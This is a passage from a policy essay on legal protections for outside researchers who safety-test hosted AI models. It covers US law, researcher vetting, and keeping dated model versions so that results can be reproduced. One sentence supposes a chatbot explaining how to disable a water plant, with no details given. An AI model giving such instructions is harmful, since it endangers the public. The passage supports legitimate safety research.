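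American lawmakers have done less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety testing from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because researchers' main obstacles were companies' terms and account suspensions, which the exemption would not have changed. California's SB 53 protects a developer's employees who report dangers, but not outsiders who discover them. The FRONTIER Act's exception for evaluation access would make it easier for a company to share a model with testers, but would not require it to.

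Companies can object that a criminal could pose as a researcher to collect working attacks. Vetting researchers before they test a model reduces that risk, and the protection would not cover anyone who used an attack to cause harm or ignored the reporting rules. Companies also benefit, because they can fix a reported flaw for every user at once. OpenAI gave the ability to correct problems after release as a reason for offering its main models through an API.

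Under a safe harbour, researchers can ask a hosted model questions, but they cannot retrain it freely or see its internal activity, as they could if they had the weights. They may also be unable to repeat earlier results. If a team found in March that a chatbot would explain how to disable a water plant, and the company changed the model in May, another team could not tell whether the first had made a mistake or the company had fixed the fault. Companies could solve part of this problem by keeping dated versions available to vetted researchers for several years. This would use some computing capacity but would not require them to publish any weights.
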